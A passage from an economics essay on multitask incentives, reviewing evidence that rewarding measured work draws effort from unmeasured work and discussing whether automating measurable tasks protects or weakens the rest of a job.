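On a flat wage, the worker still puts 2 units of effort into each task. At a rate of 1, they put 3.33 into tickets and 2.67 into warnings, so rewarding the measured work also increases the unmeasured work. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 2 to the firm, the best rate is 3, which is more than a unit of ticket effort is worth, because paying for tickets also increases effort on warnings.

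This reversal has to come from the effort the tasks require of the worker. It isn't enough for the two tasks to be worth more to the firm when someone does both well. A solved ticket may be worth far more to the firm if the customer is also satisfied, but a worker who earns $2 a ticket gets $2 either way. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, as the EIG essay says they can be, the firm has a reason to protect them, but that gives the worker no reason to do them.

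The result also depends on workers being willing to do some unrewarded work. If the liking term, −3(t1 + t2), is removed from the first cost formula, a worker on a flat wage does nothing for callers. Rewarding ticket effort then can't reduce the care callers receive, so the firm should pay the full 2 for it. Strong rewards are therefore most dangerous where staff already care about what they do, because the rewards can displace effort those staff would have given anyway.

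Finally, the firm must be unable to observe the unmeasured work. If it could measure the effort spent on callers exactly and pay 2 for each kind of effort, the worker would put 3.33 units into both, and the combined gain would be 16.67 instead of 14.67. Even a poor measure helps a little. Holmström points out that a firm can encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for whatever signs of it exist or by cutting the reward for the work that competes with it.

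The tasks also stop competing if different people do them, a remedy in the 1991 paper that bears directly on automation.

### When pay changes how people feel about the work

In the multitask model the worker's likes and dislikes never change, so if the firm stops paying by the ticket, effort returns to 2 units on each task. Many psychologists describe a different mechanism, called crowding out, in which payment weakens a person's own interest in the work. Suppose ticket bonuses made the worker like the job less, so that the 3 in the liking term fell to 2. After the bonuses ended, the worker would put only 1.33 units into each task, measured or unmeasured.

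Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how a reward could make a sensible person less motivated. A manager often knows more than the worker about the task or the worker's ability, so the worker can learn something from the offer of a reward. A large bonus for calming callers might suggest that the task is unpleasant, or that the manager doubts the worker can do it. In their model, such rewards motivate workers only weakly at first and reduce their motivation in the long run.

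The evidence that incentives crowd out people's own motivation is mixed. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering 212,468 people, found that motivation better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Motivation predicted performance with or without incentives, though less strongly when rewards depended directly on performance. These findings are correlational, and they show that incentives and motivation can coexist.

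A more direct test is to pay people for an enjoyable activity and then stop without warning. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, did this in a field experiment and reviewed over 100 earlier tests. Their results on output, productivity and quitting fitted standard economic theory better than the theory that pay crowds out motivation. They also found weaker evidence that disappointment over pay reduced quality, an effect that could be mistaken for lost interest. *Don’t pay the highly motivated too much* reports an experiment in which strong incentives crowded out motivation, but only among people who had been highly motivated. If that holds in workplaces, an average across all staff could hide lost motivation among the people who do most of the unmeasured work.

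Bonuses may also change behaviour less than either theory assumes. Zuzana Irsova and co-authors pooled economics experiments and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The remaining effect of financial incentives on performance was weak, even in the laboratory. If a bonus barely raises the effort staff put into tickets, it won't take much effort away from callers.

### Why would a sensible firm let it happen?

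The multitask model predicts that unmeasured work will fall when a firm rewards competing work, but not that it will be neglected. When effort on callers is worth 2 a unit, the best incentive rate is 1. That rate reduces effort on callers by a third, but the firm and worker are still better off together than under a flat wage. A sensible firm stops raising the rate when a further increase would lose more than it gains, and it offers no incentive if the unmeasured work is valuable enough.

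Some firms do seem to behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees bear the cost if they let the restaurant run down, whereas an employed manager with a sales bonus could do so at the company's expense.

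Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found a similar pattern in the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own salespeople when individual performance was hard to evaluate or when work other than selling mattered. Those employees earned fixed wages, whereas independent representatives earned only commission. These arrangements are hard to explain if firms simply reward whatever they can count, though firms may have had other reasons for them.

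Neglect therefore needs another cause, such as a simple mistake. Managers who see tickets in every report but never see calm callers may set the rate at 2, as though caller effort were worth nothing. If that effort is actually worth 4, the combined gain is 15.33 instead of a possible 18. The mistake will look like a success because the reports will show ticket effort more than doubling.

A firm can draw effort away from unmeasured work without paying any bonuses, because the hope of promotion also encourages measured work. Holmström argues that staff infer what their boss wants from performance indicators, and that changing only the accounting system can alter behaviour considerably. Managers who pay flat wages may believe their incentives are weak, even though a daily ranking of tickets on the office wall can influence staff as much as a large bonus.

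Short horizons can have the same effect, as when a manager's bonus depends on short-term earnings. The 1991 model is not much help here, because its makers thought it best suited to analysing pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Economists have been slow to extend it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) reports that its author knew of no earlier dynamic version of the multitask problem.

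In other cases the firm understands the loss but someone else bears most of it. Holmström thinks pressure for measurable results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and under that pressure a slightly late repair to a backup system can seem almost harmless. The spill cost BP a great deal, but it also harmed people who had no say in how BP rewarded exploration.

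Competition for staff can also draw effort away from unmeasured work. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) start from the usual result that a firm keeps incentives weak if it can see how skilled each worker is. If firms can't see this, each raises its bonus to attract or keep the people who are best at the measured task, because a large bonus appeals most to them. Workers then shift effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. Under perfect competition, incentives in their model are always stronger than is best for society. Firms would like to defer more pay, but any firm that did so alone would be at a disadvantage.

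This explanation holds even when managers are sensible. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that banks copied one another's pay because their staff would otherwise leave. Studies that Bénabou and Tirole cite found that when deregulation increased competition among American banks, executives' variable pay rose and their fixed pay fell. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a cap on bonuses could restore the balance between measured and unmeasured work, unless firms found a more wasteful way to attract talent.

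The argument is most convincing for traders, executives and star salespeople, whose skill is hard for a new employer to judge and who can easily change jobs. It applies much less to a support desk, where rivals don't compete to hire the person who closes the most tickets. If callers get too little care, the cause is more likely to be managerial error or short-term thinking, and a firm that notices can correct either without waiting for its competitors to change.

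## What happened when organisations rewarded only what they could count?

Testing the multitask model requires measuring work that the organisation itself does not measure. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, point out that if researchers can get accurate figures on quality, managers probably can too. Managers can then penalise poor work, which gives staff a reason to keep quality up even when the bonus is only for quantity. Many studies were therefore done in settings where neglect was least likely to appear.

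### Secret inspections in five factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five factories in Fujian, China, and secretly inspected their work. Managers counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most one item in twenty. They kept no record of who had made the items they checked, so workers risked little by being careless.

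A session usually lasted three days. On the first day the researchers only watched. On the second, half the workers, chosen at random, received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above their usual output. The other half received a letter encouraging them to work hard but offering no money. On the third day the two groups swapped. The bonus was generous; in one session, workers who normally earned 60 to 65 yuan a day earned an average of 25 more in bonuses.

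Meanwhile, inspectors hired by the researchers checked everything the workers produced, either in a separate room or after hours, and recorded each worker's mistakes hour by hour. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment. The experiment produced 2,272 hourly observations.

The bonus raised output by 16.2% compared with the letter of encouragement. It also raised the defect rate, meaning a worker's mistakes as a share of the mistakes they could have made, by 72.4%. The letter alone had raised output by about 9% without any detectable loss of quality, so these workers could speed up without becoming careless.

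The 72.4% figure sounds more dramatic than the raw defect rates, which averaged 0.9% at the start, 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus. It comes from a statistical model that measures proportional changes within each worker's own record, so a move from no mistakes to one counts as an enormous increase. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

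Unmeasured work clearly fell in this experiment, but the factories did not necessarily lose by it. Suppose a worker carries out 1,000 steps an hour and gets 12 wrong. With the bonus, the same worker might carry out 1,162 and get about 19 wrong, which is roughly 155 more correct steps and 7 more mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm gains unless a mistake costs it more than about 23 correct steps are worth. A gain is plausible when the mistake is a badly packed clock, but less so when it is an error in a nurse's drug round.

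The averages also hide a large difference between factories. Three of the five paid a flat hourly wage and two paid by the piece.

| Change | Workers on a flat wage | Workers on piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the encouraging letter, compared with the first day | +21.1% | +1.2% (not significant) |
| Output with the bonus, compared with the first day | +50.1% | +4.9% |
| Defect rate with the bonus, compared with the letter | +97.0% | No significant change |

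Hong and colleagues speculate that the piece-rate workers were already working about as fast as they could, so the bonus had little effort left to redirect. Workers were not assigned to flat wages or piece rates at random, and tasks differed between factories, so something other than pay may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a warning for offices, where most people earn a salary and a new bonus could change their behaviour a great deal.

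### Who sees the unrewarded part?

The secrecy mattered because workers who know that someone is checking quality will maintain it to keep their jobs. Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier run a similar experiment in one of the same factories, using tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. A bonus for quantity did not detectably reduce quality there.

An experiment with academic referees allows the same comparison within a single job. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to send in their reports on time, the reports arrived much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

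After Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, began paying fitters by the windscreen, productivity rose by more than 40% in a year. Two accounts differ on whether quality fell, but in both, penalties for poor work protected it. IZA World of Labor reports that quality fell, and that the company dealt with this by making fitters repair their bad installations before they could take new jobs. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite Safelite as a case where quality did not fall, because fitters knew that poor work would cost them money.

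In several other field experiments, stronger or more prominent rewards for quantity changed quality little. Hong and colleagues list studies by Bruce Shearer, by Oriana Bandiera and co-authors, and by Florian Englmaier and co-authors. In an experiment at a retail bank, objective performance measures raised profits even though staff had several tasks to balance. These results suggest that rewarding measured work does not always harm the rest, though some studies in this literature used temporary or irregular workers, who may behave differently from permanent staff.

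Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that a piece rate can improve quality. They hired temporary workers for two days to pack fundraising letters for a charity campaign. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. Everyone also had to look up addresses in a long list, which was dull work that the supervisors did not collect until the end of the day.

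The workers on piece rates packed 13 envelopes an hour and those on the flat wage packed 14, a difference that could be due to chance. But the piece-rate workers made only about 3 serious mistakes per 1,000 envelopes, such as putting a letter in an envelope addressed to someone else, while the flat-wage group made 34. The piece-rate workers' mistakes in the address task also fell, from 0.49 to 0.20 per envelope.

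Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the workers drew a conclusion from the pay scheme. An employer who pays by the envelope has to count envelopes, and someone who counts carefully may well check the work carefully too. A laboratory experiment supported this. In one version the person playing the manager chose how to pay, and in the other a computer chose at random, so workers could not infer from the choice how closely the manager would check. A further field experiment tested whether workers did better work simply to return the favour of higher pay, and the researchers concluded that the workers' uncertainty about checking was the better explanation.

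This is good evidence that people respond to the checking they expect, but it is a weak test of the multitask problem, because the piece rate did not increase output. If workers put no extra effort into quantity, they don't need to take any away from quality. The effect would probably wear off in a permanent job, since long-serving staff know what nobody checks.

Evidence from nursing homes suggests that recording unrewarded work may not be enough to protect it. When some quality scores for American homes became public, some unpublished measures worsened, even though inspectors still recorded them. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found no evidence that homes had cut what they spent or used to provide quality, but she did find that customers had begun to respond to the published scores. The homes seem to have shifted effort towards what prospective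 customers could see. A regulator's records may therefore protect residents less than public scores do.

The timing of monitoring also matters. Chen and Dillender found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that American nursing homes responded to their main inspection by using more and better-qualified staff, admitting fewer residents and temporarily discharging more. Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings still helped to tell better homes from worse ones, but they made an ordinary week look better than it was.

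### Paying doctors for targets

Studies in health care have run longer than those in factories, and more was at stake. In 2004 the United Kingdom made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on a list of targets, 76 of them clinical and 70 about organisation and patients' experience. The list was long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few activities.

In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not. They compared each activity with the level projected from its earlier trend.

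In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above trend. Recording whether patients smoked improved most, by more than 30 percentage points on some measures. Unrewarded care as a whole stayed on trend that year but had fallen behind by the third. Unrewarded monitoring, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure, was 5.6% below the predicted level, and seven of its nine activities were down. Unrewarded prescribing was also below trend overall, though results varied considerably between activities. Most of the prescribing measures concerned safety, such as not giving a drug to patients it might harm.

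Unrewarded care kept improving after the scheme began, but more slowly than the earlier trend implied. The conclusion that the scheme slowed this improvement therefore depends on how far the trend would have continued without it. Because the scheme began everywhere at once, there was no group of practices outside it to show this.

A later review gives some reason to doubt that the payments caused all of the shortfall in unrewarded care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarded care was typically 6.1 percentage points above trend after one year, but only 0.7 points above it after three. Since even rewarded care was by then barely above the old trend, the trend may have overstated how much care would have improved without the payments, which would explain part of the shortfall. The review found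 that unrewarded care was typically 1.9 points below trend after three years, but that figure comes from data that Doran and colleagues collected, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

Of the 30 studies in the review, only that one also followed a set of activities that the scheme had never rewarded. The other evidence on unrewarded care is thinner and mixed. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, which roughly means seeing a doctor who knows them. In interviews, many practice staff said they paid less attention to patients' own concerns. But some practices also offered a rewarded activity, such as advice on giving up smoking, to patients for whom it earned nothing. *General practice incentives*, an international review from 2026, also describes the findings on unrewarded care as mixed.

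Part of the recorded gain in rewarded care may reflect changes in recording rather than in care. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and were at the target. Some practices may also have started recording care they had always given. A rise in a rewarded measure can therefore overstate how much effort moved to rewarded work, which makes it harder to tell how much effort the rest of the job lost.

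American doctors' groups showed no such loss. In 2002 the health insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses for Californian medical groups that did well on five clinical measures. A larger scheme followed, run by six insurers that together provided about 60% of the groups' revenue. *Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared these groups with others in the Pacific Northwest that worked with PacifiCare but had no bonuses. Some rewarded measures improved, especially where the expected bonus was larger, but the study found no major improvement in quality and no notable disruption to other care.

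PacifiCare had published its quality reports since 1998, so a medical group that neglected unrewarded care risked being found out. Some investments also help both rewarded and unrewarded care. For example, a computer system that reminds patients to come in for a rewarded test can also remind them about an unrewarded one. The original bonus, at most about $30,000 a year for a group of average size, may also have been too small to shift much effort.

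### Weakening the reward

If strong rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work, weaker rewards should let that effort return. Quebec's medical specialists had traditionally earned a fee for each service. From 1999 they could instead choose a daily payment plus fees that averaged 41% of the old ones. *Physicians' multitasking and incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) followed the same doctors before and after the change.

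Those who switched provided 6.15% fewer services and spent 2.57% fewer hours seeing patients. They spent 3.81% more time on each service, on average, and 7.9% more hours on teaching and administration. These changes match the multitask model's predictions, and the government had wanted them.

The comparison is imperfect because the reform weakened the reward for services and also, through the daily payment, began paying doctors for teaching and administration. They may have done more of that work simply because it was now paid. A hospital department could switch only if all its specialists voted for it, so the results describe doctors who wanted the change. Some of the extra time per service may not have gone to patients, because Dumont and colleagues calculated it from total hours, which include the gaps between appointments. They also had no data on whether patients' health improved.

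### What school tests leave out

The dispute over teachers' pay that helped inspire the multitask model has since led to experiments. Hong and colleagues cite trials in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their pupils' results. Pupils did better on what the schemes rewarded, and the researchers found no harm to the unrewarded results they measured.

The Kenyan trial is less reassuring than this suggests. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported in 2010 that scores rose on the exams that counted towards the teachers' rewards but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but did not come to school more often or change how they taught. No measured outcome got worse, but the extra effort went into exam preparation, as opponents of test-based pay had predicted.

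Neither trial can settle whether pupils lost curiosity or a love of learning, because the unrewarded outcomes they measured were also exam results. IZA World of Labor considers love of learning almost impossible to measure. The evidence is therefore weakest on what critics worry about most, and finding no harm on other tests does not show that pupils were unharmed.

Roland Fryer and Richard Holden studied payments to pupils instead of teachers. They found that rewards for academic work led low-achieving pupils, but not high-achieving ones, to neglect other work.

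Help between colleagues is similarly hard to test for. According to IZA World of Labor, one study found that Australian manufacturing workers helped their co-workers less where promotion depended more on individual performance. Such help is close to a tacit duty, and the reward that affected it was the prospect of promotion, not a bonus.

### Neglect inside the rewarded work

The newest experiment took place in a setting much like the imaginary support desk. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (August 2026) covers six weeks in the live-chat service of one of the world's hundred largest companies. The company offered staff a bonus for resolving cases it had labelled difficult. Staff handled several chats at once and received easy and difficult cases at random.

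Customer satisfaction on the easy cases rose by 8.5%, even though they earned no bonus, and 6.7% fewer of those customers came back with the same problem. Satisfaction on the difficult cases also rose, by 5.8% on average, but it fell by 24.3% on the hardest of them.

Staff probably judged cases by their chance of earning the bonus and paid little attention to the company's label. A difficult case was worth the effort if they could probably solve it, but a nearly hopeless one took time from chats that might earn it. More able staff and those with heavier workloads drew this distinction more sharply. The customers they neglected had cases that the bonus covered, yet a manager who looked only at the average would have seen a success.

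Sales commissions can also make the rewarded work itself less profitable. IZA World of Labor describes a large software company whose commission rates rose with the value of deals a salesperson had already closed that quarter. Staff timed deals to raise their commissions and used bigger discounts to persuade customers. Discounts exceeded 35% at the start and end of the quarter but stayed below 30% in the middle. The company lost an estimated 6% to 8% of revenue. It recorded both deals and prices, but the scheme gave staff little reason to keep prices high.

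### Time, goodwill and professional pride

Most of the factory sessions were over in three days, and the workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off chance. That could exaggerate the effect, since people may pursue a bonus harder when they expect it to end soon. In a long-term job, a manager may eventually notice that a worker neglects quality, and remember it. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers' expectation of this may explain why many earlier studies found little or no loss of quality.

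The case of the British doctors suggests that neglect can also take time to appear. Their unrewarded care held up for a year and fell behind trend only later, perhaps because practices needed time to reorganise their appointments and staff around the targets. If so, an experiment lasting a few weeks will miss this slower neglect, and a firm that checks three months after a change may be reassured too soon.

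Workers who feel well treated may return the favour by doing better work, even when nobody checks or pays for quality. In an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and King King Li, a high piece rate raised the quality of workers' output, although quality did not affect their pay. In another experiment, a generous flat wage made people enter data more accurately, but not faster.

The evidence is disappointing on whether professional pride does the same in medicine and care, where many people choose the work because they want to help. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit nursing homes shifted their efforts towards the published measures just as much as profit-making ones did. Nonprofit homes tended to have fewer violations on their inspection records, so their mission may have given them a higher standard to begin with. However, a home's legal status is only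 a rough guide to how its nurses feel about their work, and none of these studies measured professional norms directly.

### From rewards to machines

All of these studies changed what people earned or what the public could see, while the same people kept doing both the counted and the uncounted work. Automation instead changes who does the counted work. The 72.4% rise in defects came from workers who could go faster by taking less care over the same clock. If software closes every ticket on the support desk, a human worker can't neglect a caller to close more tickets, so the factory figures are a poor basis for predicting what AI will do there. They also don't measure how well the software serves customers.

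The response to being watched is more likely to carry over, because some parts of people's jobs will still be recorded and others won't. Suppose the desk automates its tickets and then starts counting how many callers each person handles in an hour. Staff on flat wages would face much the same choice as the flat-wage workers in Fujian. The live-chat experiment may matter even more. If AI takes the easy cases, a larger share of the cases left for staff will be hard, and staff may no longer be able to earn a bonus they could earn before. They would then have reason to give up on the customers who most need a person.

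Automation may also end a reward, since a firm has no reason to pay people for tickets they no longer close. Similarly, the British health service stopped paying doctors for meeting some of its targets. A year later, recorded performance on those targets was typically 10.7 percentage points below the expected level, according to Ho and colleagues, although part of that drop was probably due to doctors recording less of what they did. The review has no figures on whether unrewarded care recovered once the payments stopped, which would have been the most useful evidence for a firm that automates its counted work and hopes its staff will turn to the rest.

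## Does giving measurable tasks to machines protect the rest of the job or weaken it?

Economic theory gives a good reason to expect automation to help unmeasured work. Rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work only when the same person does both. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore suggested giving the two kinds of work to different people, and a firm that gives its measured tasks to software does much the same thing.

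In one of their examples, one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches higher-level thinking at a different time of day. The school could then reward the first for test scores without giving the second any reason to drill pupils. In another example, a factory could pay machine operators by the piece if somebody else looked after the machines.

### Why separate jobs work better in theory

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked this out in a model of a firm that divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The firm can measure every task, but some measures are very noisy. The workers dislike risk and find an hour's effort equally tiring on every task.

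Under their Proposition 5, each task should be the responsibility of one person. If two people share a task, each needs the full reward before they will work on it, so the firm has to compensate two people for the risk from one noisy measure.

Proposition 6 is about which tasks to group into one job. Workers who divide their time freely will drop any task that pays less than the others for the same effort, so every task in a worker's job has to carry the same rate. Attaching a high rate to a noisy measure is expensive, because the burden of risk is ½·r·a²·n, where r is the worker's dislike of risk, a is the rate and n is the noise.

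Suppose r is 1, one worker's rate is 2 and the other's is 1. The firm must assign two equally long tasks, with noise of 4 and 0.5. The total burden is 3 if the noisier task goes to the worker on the lower rate, and 8.25 if it goes to the worker on the higher rate. The firm should therefore put the hard-to-measure tasks in one job and the easy-to-measure ones in the other.

Proposition 7 adds that the two jobs should differ even though the workers are identical. Once the firm has sorted the tasks, it gains by moving a little work out of the hard-to-measure job, because it can then lower the rate on the noisy measures and raise it only on the precise ones. The worker in the hard-to-measure job then has a lighter workload and weaker incentives.

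A machine suits the easily measured job better than any person does. It isn't risk-averse and doesn't get tired, so the firm can push for as many closed tickets as it likes. The worker in the earlier numerical example put 2 units of effort into callers on a flat wage, and only 1.33 when the firm paid a rate of 1 for tickets. If software handles the tickets, t1 is zero, the condition C2 = 0 becomes t2 − 3 = 0, and the worker puts 3 units into callers. The firm gets this improvement without a bonus or a new measure, but it needs workers who like the job, since the 3 comes entirely from the liking term.

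### Better work on fewer tasks

Automation can also improve the work people keep by giving them more time for it. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job's output as the product of how well each task is done, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. They take this idea from the economist Michael Kremer. Each worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

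For example, suppose a customer's experience equals the quality of the answer times how well staff treat the customer, each scored from 0 to 1. Rushed staff score 0.9 on answers and 0.5 on treatment, so the service scores 0.45. Software then takes over the answers and scores 0.8, and the staff use the time saved to raise treatment to 0.75. The service now scores 0.6, although the software's answers are slightly worse than the staff's were.

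Good treatment also becomes more valuable as the software improves. Raising treatment by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the service's score when the answers score 0.4, and 0.08 when they score 0.8. In this model, workers' income can therefore rise after partial automation, because people still do the tasks that limit overall quality.

Joshua Gans, who also wrote the EIG essay, gives the example of a radiologist who spends less time on routine triage and more on difficult diagnoses. But in the essay he also considers lawyers who lose 90% of their tasks to AI and have less to do. Firms would then need fewer lawyers, and the focus mechanism helps clients only if the lawyers keep their jobs.

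### How many people stay

The support desk began with ten people working a total of 400 hours a week, with half of those hours spent on counted tickets. If AI agents take all the tickets, the time left for unmeasured work depends on how many people the firm keeps. The last column assumes that staff spend 40 hours a week checking the agents' work.

| Staff kept | Hours for unmeasured work (200 before) | Change | Hours if checking takes 40 |
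|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | Doubles | 360 |
| 6 | 240 | Up by a fifth | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | None | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | Down by a fifth | 120 |

A firm can therefore dismiss half the desk's staff without reducing the time for unmeasured work, provided the software needs no supervision. But EIG points out that a cheaper or better service may attract people who previously went without it. If twice as many customers call, ten people's 400 hours will give each customer no more time than before.

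An hour moved from tickets to callers may also be worth less than an hour with callers used to be, because someone the firm hired to process forms quickly may be poor at calming people down. Economists disagree about how easily workers can shift their effort within a job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), in its comparison with earlier work, treats this as one of the two assumptions on which models of AI adoption differ. Some of the freed time is not spent on work. In a survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the share of working time that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

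Managers who worry about idle staff may respond with rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that firms will restrict personal activities most in the jobs whose results are hardest to measure, because they can't use pay to keep people's attention on the work. For example, a firm might let a salesperson on commission make private phone calls but forbid a clerk on a fixed wage from making them. If automation leaves people with only hard-to-measure work, the same reasoning suggests they will face more rules. The model covers only private business at work, but a crude rule can also restrict workers' discretion over customers. A ten-minute limit on calls would stop a worker chatting to a friend, but it would also cut off a distressed customer who needed longer.

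How many staff the firm keeps also depends on what it knows. A manager who understood the value of unmeasured work would keep adding staff until another hour of it was worth no more than the wage. But the desk's records give a manager no basis for choosing a number, because after automation the staff close no tickets and the records would look the same with ten people, four or none. Before automation, the ticket count at least gave the firm a reason to employ people, who also did the uncounted work.

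### Work that comes attached to other work

The argument so far has assumed that the measured task can be separated from the rest of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that quality and output often cannot be separated, because a worker may be able to save time on a task by paying less attention to its details. They admitted that their model exaggerates a firm's freedom to sort tasks and caricatures how firms construct jobs.

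The widow who rang to close her husband's account received care, although she rang only about the form. If she can now close the account through an automated service, she may never speak to anyone, however much free time the staff have.

Tacit duties often depend on counted work in the same way. The person who warned the engineers about an odd error had noticed it while closing three tickets. Noticing it took almost no time, so it doesn't appear in the table of staff hours. Ten people with 400 free hours can't report a pattern in complaints they never read. New staff may also have learned the job from those tickets.

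The multitask model can represent this loss. In the earlier example where closing tickets made it easier to warn the engineers, a worker on a flat wage put 2 units of effort into each task. If software closes the tickets, t1 is zero and the worker puts only 1 unit into warnings. Automation halves the unmeasured effort here, whereas it raised the effort spent on callers by half. The effect depends on whether doing the counted task hinders or helps the uncounted one.

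A firm could have the software report repeated complaints, perhaps more reliably than tired staff did. But nobody will ask for this unless they know the staff were doing it.

### What makes a job expensive to split

Some jobs are too costly to split between a person and a machine. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. If splitting the job costs little, the paper calls it a weak bundle, and AI takes over one task, leaving the person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, where splitting is expensive, the person keeps both tasks and AI makes them better at the whole job.

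In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong. A firm may be unable to tell in advance which task a customer will need. For example, a routine call about a bug may uncover a serious problem with the account. Doing one task may also make a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who has seen only the image.

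When several people or machines produce something together, it is hard to tell who contributed what, and this difficulty keeps tasks together and protects the human job. For example, if AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, a bank or regulator will want somebody to blame.

Customer service could be a strong bundle, meaning a job whose tasks are hard to separate. Yanhui Wu spent time with a leading Chinese customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. According to Silicon Continent, the firm still relied on people to recognise what customers left unsaid and to prevent exchanges that end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from routine work would mean switching constantly between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high". This is one firm's experience, but it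 is a direct report of managers keeping measurable and hard-to-measure work together because separating it would take too much coordination.

The history of travel agents is more ambiguous. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment fell to more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Silicon Continent attributes this rise to the remaining agents keeping the harder part of the job, such as planning complicated trips. That fits the focus mechanism, but the average may have risen only because lower-paid agents left, without anyone's work improving. Earnings also don't show what happened to customers who used to get some advice with their ticket and can't afford a planning fee.

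### Hand-offs and the steps between them

Passing work between people, or between people and machines, takes time and loses information. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) explains when a firm will divide work anyway. In its model, a job's wage bill is the total skill it needs multiplied by the total time it takes. Suppose two tasks each need one unit of skill and one of time. They cost 1 + 1 = 2 as separate jobs but 2 × 2 = 4 as one job, because the firm pays for both skills all the time, though the worker uses only one at once. Combining the tasks is worthwhile only if it saves more than 2 in hand-off costs.

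Firms can also avoid hand-offs by giving AI a chain of neighbouring steps. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that this may be worthwhile even when people would do some of the steps better. One very difficult step can still interrupt the chain. But if people do a middle step only somewhat better than AI, the firm may give that step to AI to save two hand-offs, and that step may have been where someone noticed a problem. The worker then needs only enough skill to check the final output.

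How automation changes the rest of a job also depends on the machine. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) predicts that automation will split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it. When running the machine takes knowledge that only the job holder has, automation tends to widen the job instead. Anyone can pass work to a password-reset tool, for example, but a system for settling complaints may need someone who knows the customer's history.

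AI may weaken bundles that are now strong. In the same paper, Gans shows that AI can redraw jobs without automating anything, if it reduces the information lost in a hand-off. An AI summary of a customer's last ten calls could reduce that loss, and might make it easier to split jobs that the Hangzhou firm would now keep whole. According to Markus' Academy's summary of a talk, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano regards unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. If coordination becomes much easier, he expects AI to take more of the tasks and leave only "shells of jobs".

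Evidence on whether jobs are splitting is scarce. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied job postings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others, and combined tasks that clients had less often requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. At least in this market, AI has not simply broken work into smaller pieces. But freelance projects are work that clients have already separated from the rest of their business, so they are a poor guide to jobs with many tacit duties. The study also compares projects that use AI with projects that don't, rather than following jobs as they are automated.

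These models are weak on the question of neglect because they all assume that the firm knows what it will lose by splitting a job. A firm will notice if staff and software keep passing the same customer back and forth, because calls take longer, but it may not notice that the engineers have stopped receiving warnings. If a strong bundle looks weak in the accounts, the firm will split a job that it should have kept together.

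### AT&T's telephone operators

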